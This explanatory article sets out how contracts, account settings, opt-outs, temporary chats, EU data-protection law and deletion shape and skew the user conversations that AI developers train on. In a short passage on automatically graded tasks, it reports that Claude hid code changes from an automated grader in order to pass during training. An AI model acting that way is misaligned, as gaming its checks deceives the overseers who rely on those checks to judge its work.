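# How consent rules and opt-outs skew the user data available for alignment training

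## How do AI developers learn from users' conversations?

Companies that run AI assistants, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), train new models partly on deployment data, meaning the conversations, ratings and behavioural records that accumulate when people use a released AI product. Developers want this data because it contains users' actual requests, which nobody can fully predict, and some evidence of whether the answers were good.

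Developers can't train on much of this data, though, because business contracts, account settings and regional law exclude many conversations, and users delete others. The remaining deployment data is the trainable pool. A small pool would matter little if it were a random sample of all conversations, because even a small fraction of ChatGPT's traffic is an enormous amount of text. But the pool may suffer from selection bias, an error that arises when the people in a dataset differ systematically from the people it should represent. For example, a pollster who interviews passers-by on a shopping street at eleven on a weekday morning will miss most people with office jobs, even after interviewing ten times as many people at that hour.

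### From the chat window to a training update

Developers build an assistant in two broad stages. During pre-training, the model processes a vast amount of text and learns to predict the next word. Anthropic's privacy policy on model training describes the result as something like a sophisticated autocomplete. Post-training turns this model into an assistant with particular behaviour. A freshly pre-trained model given the line "How do I descale a kettle?" may well continue with four more household questions, because web pages often contain lists of them. After post-training, it answers the question, for example by suggesting vinegar. Conversations can be used in either stage, but most alignment training (making a model behave as its developers and users want) happens in post-training, so a skewed pool of conversations matters most there.

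Suppose a tenant with a free account asks an assistant to write to a landlord about a broken boiler. The tenant replies to the first draft with "too formal, and shorter please", copies the second draft and presses the thumbs-up button.

The developer logs the conversation along with information about the user. Google's privacy notice for the Gemini apps (2026), for example, lists general location, subscription details and context from connected devices among the data Google collects. So a developer may know quite a lot about the user, including whether they pay. Before training on the conversation, it must check whether it is allowed to, under rules that differ sharply between personal and business plans.

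Anthropic states on its privacy help pages that it automatically separates permitted chats from the user's ID, such as an email address, before using them. Personal details in the chat itself, such as a landlord's name or the address of a flat, are still there. Developers rely on filters for those, which OpenAI describes in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* as a way to reduce personal information, a more modest aim than removing it. Separating chats from user IDs may also make skew harder to detect, because without some other marker the developer can't easily tell whether a thousand complaints came from a thousand people or from twenty.

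How developers select conversations for training is the least clear step. They remove near-duplicates, and OpenAI uses safety classifiers to screen out harmful material, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety and testing document published with the model. Developers have published little about how they choose among the millions of ordinary conversations that remain. For one set of safety tests, OpenAI picked cases in which its existing models were falling short. Developers might sensibly choose training material the same way, but this is a guess.

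The developer then has to turn the exchange into a training signal. The tenant's thumbs-up is explicit feedback, a deliberate judgement. Copying the second draft and complaining about formality are implicit feedback, because the developer has to infer a judgement from what the tenant did. The maker of the code editor Cursor, for example, trains on signals of this kind. Implicit feedback is plentiful because users don't have to rate anything, but it is ambiguous. The tenant may have copied the second draft because it was good, or because the flat was freezing and they would have sent any letter. A developer can also ask a paid reviewer or another model which draft is better.

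Training comes last. A new model produces far too many answers during training for people to rate, so developers first train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer. They then use its scores to train the assistant, a method called reinforcement learning. After many thousands of pairs like the tenant's two drafts, the reward model might learn to score plain letters higher than stiff ones. Later, the new assistant writes two versions of a letter to a bank during training, and no human reads either. The reward model scores the plain one 0.8 and the stiff one 0.3, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that plain letters become slightly more likely. People who later ask the assistant for a letter to a bank are then more likely to get the style that tenants and other raters preferred.

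### Three uses of the same conversation

A developer could use the boiler conversation as a prompt for a model to practise on, as an example for it to imitate, or as a judgement of the quality of its answers. A skewed user base causes a different problem in each case.

If a conversation is used only as a source of prompts, the developer keeps the user's request and discards the rest. The new model writes new answers, which are scored with a reward model, a written checklist or an automatic test. The user's reaction to the original answer isn't used. If few people in the pool draft tender documents, the model gets little practice at them and is probably worse at writing them, but the standard for judging them doesn't change. The developer can also fill this kind of gap fairly easily by paying people to write the missing requests.

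In imitation training, a model learns to reproduce the reply to each request, so it picks up the subject matter and also how long replies are, how much they explain and how much background knowledge the reader needs. A model trained mostly on replies to quick household questions may explain basics, such as what a load-bearing wall is, to structural engineers who already know them. The developer keeps some control because it can discard weak replies or have someone rewrite them before training.

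Skewed data has the widest effect when it consists of users' judgements. A tenant's thumbs-up helps train the reward model, whose scores then apply to every kind of request, including requests from people whose conversations were never collected. If auditors are missing from the data, and they care more than most people about an assistant telling them they are wrong, the assistant learns other people's idea of a good answer and applies it to audits. This is hard to notice during training because the reward model produces a score for an audit memo just as it does for a letter about a boiler. OpenAI's trouble with a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, in which thumbs ratings played a part, is an example of a problem with this kind of data.

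Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, divides post-training data into instruction-tuning data (requests paired with good answers), reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 refers to prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning. Neither company states how much of each kind comes from users and how much from people it pays.

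### What else goes into alignment training

Users are one source among several, and a skew among them matters less wherever the others carry the weight.

Paid annotators are the oldest alternative to user data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes hiring workers through data platforms to choose between responses, evaluate safety and attack the model to expose its weaknesses. OpenAI reports in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real knowledge work. Such data might replace some of what developers can't use because of business contracts. But the professionals are reconstructing their jobs for a fee, and they can leave out whatever makes the real task awkward.

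Developers can train a model on written principles without collecting votes from users. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic trains the model to follow a document of principles, such as "Please choose the response that is most respectful of everyone's privacy". The values come from whoever wrote the document, which removes the sampling problem but puts a great deal of trust in the writers.

Developers also use their own models to generate conversations. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, among others, to produce synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, partly for subjects, languages and formats where specialised training data is scarce. Such data could replace at least the prompts that missing users would have written. But if user ratings shaped the older models, their text may carry over some of the skew in those ratings.

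Finally, some tasks have checkable answers, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a program that must pass a set of tests. A computer grades them, so it makes no difference who the users are. This grading can fail, however. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that during some training exercises Claude hid code changes from the automated grader in order to pass. Other tasks, such as writing a letter to a landlord, have no single correct answer. Automated tests cannot settle questions of tone, tact, length or willingness to contradict someone, and users' judgements probably count most on these questions.

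### What developers disclosed in 2026

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data. California's took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post documentation before they make a new generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians (the legal database AGORA reproduces the text). *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, lists the twelve required items. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (general ranges are allowed) and whether the data contains personal information, but not the share of the data that came from users.

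OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long and lists public data, data from partners, synthetic data, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The last category combines data from ordinary users with data from salaried researchers. OpenAI gives the size of its data as "trillions of tokens", a token being a word or a piece of one. Anthropic's document is more structured, but Goodwin found that neither company identifies specific datasets. The AI company xAI went to court instead, arguing among other things that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets.

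The European Union's AI Act also requires a public summary, on an official template that has a section for user data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. Enforcement started on 2 August, and the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin now counts 80 summaries in its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

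These summaries show that the large developers train on users' conversations. Google lists user chats with the Gemini apps. Anthropic lists chats and coding sessions that users have allowed it to use, along with anything they send through the thumbs and feedback buttons, and adds that it may include data from its own employees' use of unreleased models. In its entry for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ticked "No" for user interactions with the model itself and "Yes" for interactions with its other products, including ChatGPT and Codex (its coding agent). This is probably because the public had not yet used GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI trained it, so the conversations came from people talking to its predecessors.

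System cards are a poorer guide. OpenAI listed users as a data source in the GPT-5.6 card in July. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, mentions only "diverse datasets", although the company's European summary, dated one day earlier, names ChatGPT conversations. Anthropic leaves user data out of its description of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 but lists it for Claude Opus 5.5. Outsiders cannot tell whether that reflects a difference in training or only in drafting, and the OpenAI case suggests that an omission is weak evidence that user data was not used.

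The data that Anthropic says users have "explicitly permitted" for training may include chats from people who never changed the default setting. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* records that since 25 September 2025 the company may train on chats unless the user turns this setting off.

No developer publishes what share of its post-training data comes from users, or how that share divides between prompts, examples and judgements. European rules don't require developers to release detailed breakdowns of their datasets, according to Tech Policy Press. The disclosures that are required also lack detail. In its review of *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab gave Anthropic's user-data section 45% for transparency, noting that the company does not list the services it collected the data from. A token count would reveal little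 about users' influence, because there is far more pre-training text than user data, and a modest number of ratings can shape a reward model that then scores everything.

OpenAI does disclose that it also uses the pool for testing. To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, would behave after release, it had the model rewrite the final reply in past ChatGPT conversations and counted how often the new replies broke OpenAI's content rules. It used only conversations from users who allow their data to be used for model improvement. Users who had refused were therefore missing from both the training data and the test, so a fault that appeared mainly in their conversations could go uncorrected in training and unnoticed in testing.

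## Which conversations do contracts and account settings keep out of training?

In most cases, the type of account determines whether a conversation can be used for training, regardless of how useful it would be. If a tenant uses a free ChatGPT account to write a letter about a broken boiler, OpenAI may train on the exchange unless the tenant has opted out. But if a housing lawyer asks for nearly the same letter through a law firm's ChatGPT Enterprise account, OpenAI does not train on it by default.

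### Business plans and the API

OpenAI and Anthropic keep organisations' conversations out of training by default. OpenAI excludes everything from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, and from its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) excludes Claude for Work, the company's government and education products, and its API, including when customers reach the API through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

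The API exclusion also covers ordinary consumers who talk to these models through products such as a shop's help desk or a language-learning app, rather than through ChatGPT or Claude. The shop or the app's maker is the API customer, so the business rule applies to these conversations. Business exclusions therefore remove a good deal of casual use along with business material such as tender documents and audit memos.

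The rule exists mostly for legal reasons. When an organisation buys Claude for Work, it becomes the "controller" of the data its staff submit, meaning it decides how the data may be used. Anthropic is a "processor" and handles the data on the customer's instructions. A law firm or hospital owes confidentiality to its clients or patients and would struggle to buy the product on other terms. Someone with a personal plan gets the developer's standard terms.

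Organisations can opt back in to sharing their data. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* explains that the owner of an API account can agree to share its traffic, and that some customers who do so get free tokens in return. Eligible customers get up to 250,000 or 1 million free tokens a day on the larger models, depending on how much they already spend, and ten times as many on the smaller ones. Enterprise customers can't share their traffic this way, and neither can customers with "zero data retention", under which OpenAI doesn't store their data.

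Under a narrower scheme, described in *About the Development Partner Program*, Anthropic invites organisations to share only their Claude Code sessions, which are sessions with its coding agent. One administrator's decision covers every member, and Anthropic keeps the sessions for up to two years. Administrators who prepay can join by clicking a button, while those who pay by invoice have to ask their account executive whether they are eligible.

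The business data that companies share through these schemes is unlikely to resemble the business data that contracts exclude. A start-up watching its costs has a good reason to share its traffic in exchange for a million free tokens a day, while a bank has very little reason to and isn't allowed to if it has an Enterprise contract. Anthropic's programme collects only coding data. The shared data therefore probably comes disproportionately from small software companies, but this is a guess based on the terms on offer, and only participation figures could confirm it.

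*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that enterprise customers can now keep their prompts and responses on their own servers. The change concerns storage, and Anthropic already excluded business data from training by default. But a developer can't train on old conversations it doesn't hold, even if the customer later allows it.

### The training setting on personal plans

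Personal plans, by contrast, allow training by default. In ChatGPT, the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on until the user turns it off. Users who turn it off keep their chat history, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*.

Opting out of training completely can require changing more than one OpenAI setting, though. Voice mode has its own control. Codex has a separate setting for whether OpenAI can train on additional context from the user's coding environment, and changing the ChatGPT setting doesn't affect it. People who use ChatGPT without signing in can also opt out, but OpenAI saves their choice only in that browser, so they presumably have to opt out again on another device. For a linked teenager's account, a parent or guardian may make the choice, as OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains. Some people who believe they have opted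 out are probably still contributing data because their choice didn't cover all of these cases.

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on a consumer's chats only if the person had explicitly agreed. On 28 August 2025 it announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans, which also cover Claude Code used from those accounts. Existing users saw a pop-up window and had until 8 October to decide whether to allow training on their chats. After that date they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude. New users choose when they sign up.

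Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms, classes Anthropic's policy change as a switch from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic presents it as giving users a choice, and everyone does have to pass through a screen that offers one. "Opt-out" describes the policy's default better, but Anthropic's users have at least seen the question, whereas a ChatGPT user can go for years without opening the settings menu.

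Anthropic's new terms apply only to new and resumed chats. A conversation left untouched since 2024 stays out of training, but adding one more question to it brings it under the new terms. Anthropic also keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. This gives people who are willing to help improve Claude, but object to five years of storage, a reason to refuse training.

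The two companies also differ in how they treat conversations from before an opt-out. OpenAI promises not to use new conversations after someone opts out, which leaves open what happens to the old ones. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the company also stops using stored chats in future training runs, so a late opt-out can remove years of conversations from the next model's training data. The company can't remove them from models it has already trained or from runs already under way.

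OpenAI lets a limited number of staff and contractors view users' content to improve its models, but not if the user has opted out. Paid reviewers who work from real conversations therefore see the same reduced pool that is available for training, and their judgements can't make up for the people whose chats are missing from it.

### Temporary chats

Users can also keep a single conversation out of training. ChatGPT has "temporary chats", which OpenAI doesn't use to improve its models, although it may store a copy for up to 30 days for safety. If the user saves the chat, the account's usual setting applies. In the consumer version of *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic promises not to train on Claude's incognito chats, even when the user has otherwise allowed training.

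Temporary chats can skew the training data in a way that opt-out rates don't measure. Someone might leave the training setting on and ask ChatGPT about recipes and spreadsheets, then open a temporary chat to ask about a lump in their breast. This person would count as a full participant, but the developer would train on the everyday chats and not on the one where tact and accuracy mattered most. If many people use temporary chats this way, the data will have too few conversations about sensitive subjects, even from users who never opted out.

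Nobody outside the companies knows how common this is. The effect may also be small, because people confide a great deal in ordinary chats. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), a legal study of five chatbots, cites research in which users routinely shared health details, relationship problems and professional secrets, and often misunderstood how companies handle what users type. People who don't know that ordinary chats can end up in training have little reason to open temporary ones.

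### The rules at six developers

Two studies compare the rules across companies. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default and typically exclude enterprise customers' data. Christakis examined ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and xAI's Grok in February 2026 and found that all five companies behind them also train on chats by default.

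The table combines these findings with OpenAI's and Anthropic's own current pages. The rows for the other four companies are based on older evidence, and those companies may have changed their rules since. A dash marks an unconfirmed rule.

| Developer | Trains on personal plans by default | Can users refuse? | Some of what stays out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, in settings | Business workspaces, API, temporary chats | OpenAI, late 2026 |
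| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, in settings | Business plans, API, incognito chats | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Google | Yes | Yes, but the route is unclear | Teenagers' chats, unless they opt in | King and colleagues, May 2025; default confirmed by Christakis, February 2026 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Chats of signed-in under-18s, contents of uploaded files | King and colleagues, May 2025 |
| Meta | Yes | No clear route | Private messages on Meta's other products | King and colleagues, May 2025 |
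| xAI | Yes | – | – | Christakis, February 2026 |

King and colleagues contradict themselves about Google. Their summary table lists Google as offering an opt-out, but their text groups it with Meta as offering no clear way to opt out. Their finding on Amazon is also weaker than "all six" suggests. Amazon's privacy policy doesn't mention AI training, so they relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may use interactions to improve its AI models.

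Both studies describe what companies allow themselves to do. Christakis states that the study does not audit what happens inside the companies, and King and colleagues assume that a company that reserves the right to train on chats does so. This assumption is reasonable for the large developers, given their European disclosures, but a company may have the right to use a particular conversation and never train on it.

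The age rules in the table also keep some minors' chats out of training. Anthropic doesn't accept users under 18, and Microsoft lets teenagers use Copilot but doesn't train on their chats. King and colleagues think Amazon, Meta and OpenAI probably train on chats from users aged 13 and over, mainly because their policies don't treat older children separately. Models trained on chats from Claude and ChatGPT users may therefore have learned from quite different numbers of schoolchildren.

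### Does paying change the default?

Paying for a personal plan doesn't by itself keep conversations out of training for the main chatbots. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* says that data sharing is on for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Anthropic offers the same setting to Free, Pro and Max users. Someone on the most expensive personal plan, who may use it for work all day, is therefore subject to the same terms as an occasional free user.

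Millions of individuals pay for personal plans but don't get the default privacy that paying organisations get. Discussions of the subject often miss this because they treat "paying" and "business" as the same thing. King and colleagues, for example, describe a two-tiered system in which ordinary consumers have to opt out while "paying customers" have privacy by default. Based on contracts alone, one would expect too few business accounts in the pool, but not necessarily too many free ones. Free users could still be overrepresented if paying users refuse training more often, but the default rules wouldn't be the cause.

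Under Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API, which developers use to build Gemini into their own software, the company could use prompts and responses from the unpaid service to improve its products, but not those from the paid service. Google could therefore use a student's early experiments on the free allowance, but if the project became a company and started paying, Google could no longer use its new traffic, which would now involve real customers. OpenAI's free tokens create a milder version of the same skew, since they appeal most to customers who are concerned about cost.

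### Coding tools

Programmers are a useful test case because many do the same kind of work under individual and business accounts. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, has trained on interactions with its Copilot assistant from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opts out. It excludes Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* reports that student and teacher accounts are also exempt. Anyone who had already told GitHub not to collect this data for product improvement stays opted out.

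GitHub collects unusually rich data, including prompts, the code around the user's cursor, file names, project structure, thumbs ratings, and the suggestions the user accepted or modified. Those accepted and modified suggestions are very useful implicit feedback, because a programmer who accepts a suggested function and then rewrites half of it shows which half was wrong.

GitHub also excludes code based on who owns it. Suppose a freelancer with a personal Pro+ plan works on three projects: a hobby game, a private project for a local bakery, and a repository (a project's store of code) belonging to an insurer's enterprise account. GitHub may train on the interactions from the game. It may also train on those from the bakery project, even though the repository is private, because its promise about private code covers only code "at rest", meaning in storage, and not the snippets that Copilot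 processes while the freelancer types. GitHub excludes the insurer's project, whatever plan the freelancer has.

Employers keep still more work out of the training data. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* requires staff to use university-managed Business or Enterprise licences for the university's code, unless they have turned off training on a personal plan and obtained written approval in advance. If other large institutions respond in the same way, GitHub will get plenty of hobby projects and freelance work, but rather little of the old, sprawling, heavily reviewed code that big organisations maintain. Those organisations' programmers may still appear in the data through personal accounts they use in the evening, but without the code they work on for their employers.

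Cursor has a setting called Privacy Mode, which in 2025 was available on both free and paid plans. When it was on, Cursor's maker didn't train on the user's code, and outside model providers had agreed not to keep it. When it was off, the company could store prompts, code snippets and edits and train on them. Privacy Mode was on by default for members of a team, so Cursor's training data, like GitHub's, came mostly from people working on their own.

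### What a refusal does not cover

If someone who has opted out of training rates a response, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic may also train on consumers' rated conversations, which it stores for up to five years. Christakis objects that one click can "silently override" the user's earlier decision, and recommends that ratings not override opt-outs. "Silently" may be a little strong, since OpenAI's documentation shows a feedback form with a notice that the company may train on the chat, though few people annoyed enough to press thumbs-down will read it.

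Anthropic applies the exception to businesses as well. According to its page for commercial customers, also called *Is my data used for model training?*, it may train on chats that these customers report through the thumbs buttons. An employee can thus release a conversation that the company's contract would otherwise keep out of training. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can prevent this by switching the buttons off. OpenAI is stricter with API customers. In the Playground, its web page for trying out prompts, the button for sharing feedback appears only after the account's owner has enabled it.

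This exception changes the likely skew. Suppose a subscriber who has opted out holds 300 conversations in a year and presses thumbs-down in two of them. OpenAI may train on those two but not on the other 298. The two are hardly typical, because something in them prompted the subscriber to rate them. The subscriber is almost absent from a dataset of ordinary conversations, but in a dataset made up only of ratings counts as much as anyone else who rated two answers.

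Opting out removes people's prompts and implicit feedback far more thoroughly than their explicit ratings. That is mildly reassuring because ratings can have a lot of influence. But people who guard their privacy may also avoid the rating buttons, and the companies that worry most about confidentiality are probably the ones that disable them. A developer that relies more on implicit feedback, such as copied drafts and accepted code, loses even the partial correction that ratings from opted-out users provide.

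Safety review is another exception. If Anthropic's automated classifiers flag a conversation, the company may use it for safety research and to train its internal trust and safety models, whether or not the user has allowed training. These models, which detect misuse, can therefore learn from people who are missing from the rest of the training data, but only from their flagged conversations. The exception doesn't mean that those conversations train Claude to do ordinary tasks.

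OpenAI makes an exception to its training opt-out for sensitive security work done through its Trusted Access programmes, such as Daybreak Blue. It may use content from Daybreak sessions on a personal account to improve its models even if the user has turned training off. OpenAI says it does this to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. The user's ordinary chats stay out of training. The exception therefore brings back data from a small group of specialists whom the setting would otherwise remove, whereas most professional work is excluded.

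Usage statistics, such as how often people come back or abandon a chat, probably include people who have opted out of training. In its privacy policy, OpenAI (2026) reserves the right to strip identifying details from personal data and use the result to analyse how people use its services, add features and conduct research. It states this separately from the training opt-out. King and colleagues record that Anthropic has used similar language.

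A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups and compares how the groups behave, may also include people who have refused training. OpenAI's wording is broad enough to allow this, though it doesn't mention such tests. If they do include everyone, a person who has refused training still has some influence on which of two candidate models OpenAI releases, though none on how it trains them.

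## What do regional law and deletion remove?

In the European Union, companies' contracts and default settings have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. An account setting removes one person's data from training, while a dispute with a regulator can exclude a whole region's. Users can also delete conversations, whatever their settings.

### Consent and legitimate interests

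The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, including most conversations tied to an account. For training, the two realistic options are consent and "legitimate interests". With consent, the company asks first and trains only on data from people who agree. With legitimate interests, it doesn't have to ask, but users' interests must not override its reasons for using the data, and users have a right to object.

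The choice between consent and legitimate interests matters mostly because of people who do nothing. Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant, of whom 100 would agree to training if asked, 100 would object, and 800 would ignore the question. The developer can use data from 100 people if it relies on consent and from 900 if it relies on legitimate interests. The consent pool is much smaller and less typical of users, because everyone in it actively agreed. The larger pool lacks only the objectors, but they may be the cautious professionals the developer would like to learn from. A compulsory question, such as Anthropic's 2025 pop-up, produces a pool somewhere in between because few people leave it unanswered.

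According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*, developers often rely on legitimate interests already, though whether the law allows this has been disputed. Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, to address the question. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted in December 2024, the board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training, but only if the company passes a three-step test.

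First, the company's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative, and developing a conversational assistant can qualify. Second, the training must be necessary, so the company has to consider whether it could reach the same goal less intrusively or with less data. This second condition limits the amount of data more than its make-up, because a developer that needs only a tenth of its chats could pick that tenth at random.

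The last step weighs the company's interest against the users', and much depends on what users could reasonably expect. A line in a privacy policy isn't enough to establish that. The EDPB suggests that regulators also consider whether the data changes the service only for the person who supplied it or for every customer. The tenant who asked for a shorter letter about the boiler may not have expected the request to change the letters strangers write to their banks.

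The board also cites a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in a case between Meta and the German competition authority. The court thought it "doubtful" that improving a product could override users' interests, given the scale of the processing and the fact that users couldn't reasonably expect it, particularly if the user was a child. A company that relies on legitimate interests therefore has a good reason to leave out children's data, which would make the people in the data older, on average, than the user base.

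If the balance seems to go against the company, it can add safeguards. The EDPB's examples include replacing real names with fake ones and offering an unconditional opt-out before any processing starts. Such an opt-out goes further than Article 21, the GDPR's right to object, which the privacy campaign group noyb describes as an opt-out "in specific cases". So the switches in ChatGPT and Claude, which people can use without giving a reason, offer more than Article 21 alone. They also presumably help the companies argue that their training is lawful.

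These switches don't help the landlord, whose name and alleged neglect of a boiler are in the tenant's chat. The landlord may have no account and probably doesn't know the chat exists. So in practice, almost all the refusals that affect the pool come from users, even though the conversations are often about someone else.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to settle the legal question with its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's data laws. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would have confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards and an unconditional right to object. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, welcomed this because it thought the EDPB had left companies without meaningful certainty.

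The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted a joint opinion in February 2026. noyb's *Digital Omnibus* reports that they didn't strictly oppose Article 88c but thought it clarified little, since companies would still have to carry out the three-step test. The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, then opposed the article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* describes a Council draft of 15 April that explicitly rejected it.

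Within about six months, the Council brought the idea back. Its negotiating position, agreed on 21 October 2026, includes an Article 88bis that would let companies process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but noyb lists Germany as supporting it.

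noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the text a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make nearly any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. Cornelißen reads it more narrowly. Article 88bis relies on the existing legitimate-interests clause, which already includes the balancing test, so the test would stay. That seems the better reading, and it fits what the regulators said about the Commission's version. But noyb has a good point about the safeguards. The Council's text refers to the right to object in Article 21, which would apply anyway, whereas the Commission had offered an unconditional right. Under the Council's version, a company that decided to demand reasons from people who opt out might be on firmer ground than it would have been under the Commission's.

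None of this is law yet. White (2026) explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the institutions can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Even if the Council's position is adopted, the pool of user data may not change much at first, because the main chatbots already train on consumers' chats by default. The new article would matter more to companies that have kept European data out of training because they were unsure of the law.

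The Council's proposed rule on sensitive data could do more to change the mix of conversations. Training data could contain health information and other specially protected data only as a residue that companies hadn't collected on purpose. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. Suppose the tenant mentions that the cold flat has made a child's asthma worse. A developer that searches its data thoroughly might remove that sentence, or discard the whole chat to be safe. Developers that comply more carefully would therefore train their models on less data from people who talk about illness.

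### Meta's pause in Europe

Meta's plan to train on Europeans' public social media posts shows how much data a regulator can delay the use of, and for how long. The posts aren't strictly deployment data, since they aren't conversations with an assistant, but the same law and regulators apply to both.

In 2024 Meta told users that it would train its language models on posts, photos and captions from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model* reports that people had until 26 June to opt out. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) intervened before then, with support from Hamburg's data protection commissioner, and on 14 June it welcomed Meta's decision to pause the plan across the EU and the wider European Economic Area. The Irish regulator could affect the whole region because most of the large American technology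 companies have their EU base in Ireland.

Meta returned in 2025 with a revised plan. According to the DPC, the changes included clearer notices to all users, a longer notice period, an easier objection form that worked inside the apps, and instructions for making published posts private so that Meta wouldn't train on them. People could object without giving reasons and had until 26 May to keep all their data out of training, which could begin the next day, according to heise online's *Meta is allowed to use your public data* (2025). The DPC also asked Meta to report that October on how well the safeguards were working, according to Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025). There seems to have been no later suspension, so the restriction has probably ended for good.

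The pause lasted more than eleven months, but it removed much less data than that suggests. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) reports that Meta announced it would use all public information on adults' profiles, including past information. A public photo caption written in Lisbon during the pause was therefore missing from models Meta trained in those months, but later models could learn from it.

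A similar pause for a chatbot might cause a more lasting loss of data. Public posts usually stay online for years, but a developer may store a chat for only a few weeks if it has no permission to train on it. Anthropic's 2025 terms also didn't cover old chats that users left untouched, whereas Meta's plan did cover old posts. Whether a lifted restriction still affects the available data in late 2026 therefore depends partly on whether the company kept the old data and may now use it.

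Some people are still missing from Meta's European data because they objected in time or made their posts private. To object, they had to notice a message, find a form and act by a deadline. The data therefore probably underrepresents people who follow privacy news and overrepresents people who abandoned their accounts years earlier and left their old posts public.

### What a missing region takes with it

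European users don't appear to be missing as a group from the main chatbots' data, judging by the default settings recorded by Christakis, a European lawyer. But regulators have stopped one large company before and could stop another. Some companies may also leave out a country because its law is unclear, before any regulator acts.

How much a developer would lose without a country's data depends on what it can get elsewhere. Without Finland, it would lose most of its conversations in Finnish. If it lost Portugal, it would still have plenty of Portuguese from Brazil, but its models would learn Brazilian vocabulary and manners, and users in Lisbon would notice. Losing Ireland would barely reduce its English data but would remove most questions about Irish pensions and school admissions.

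Data from a particular legal setting is harder to replace than data in a particular language. A tenant in Hamburg with a broken boiler may be entitled to pay less rent until the landlord repairs it, and a good letter to the landlord would mention this. A model can learn the rule from public legal texts during pre-training, but those texts don't include a German user's reply that the draft relies on English law or that no landlord in Germany would take it seriously. Paid experts could supply some of these corrections if the developer knew which ones to ask for.

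Local norms matter most when the data consists of judgements. Suppose most people in the pool live in countries where a letter to a landlord can be fairly chatty, and they give chatty letters a thumbs-up. The reward model may then give a high score to a chatty letter in German, which the recipient might find rude, because nobody in the pool was there to give it a thumbs-down. This follows from how reward models work, but the size of the effect would depend on how much the developer relied on user ratings and how many German speakers it paid to check the results.

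A region can also become underrepresented without any ban. If people in one country object twice as often as people in another, perhaps after a newspaper campaign, the developer gets fewer conversations from that country even though the law is the same in both.

### What happens to a deleted conversation

When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from the account's history immediately, but removing it from the company's servers takes longer. Christakis notes that OpenAI schedules audio and video clips from its voice mode for deletion within 30 days after the user deletes the chat, unless it needs them for security or legal reasons. At Anthropic, deletion overrides the five-year storage period for people who allow training, so they can agree to training in general and still withdraw a particular chat.

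Every provider that Christakis studied reserves the right to have people read conversations, and reviewed copies can remain for up to three years after the user deletes the original. Safety scores, which record the results of automated checks for misuse, may last for seven years. A company that keeps a reviewed copy doesn't necessarily train on it, but the user's deletion alone doesn't prevent the company from doing so.

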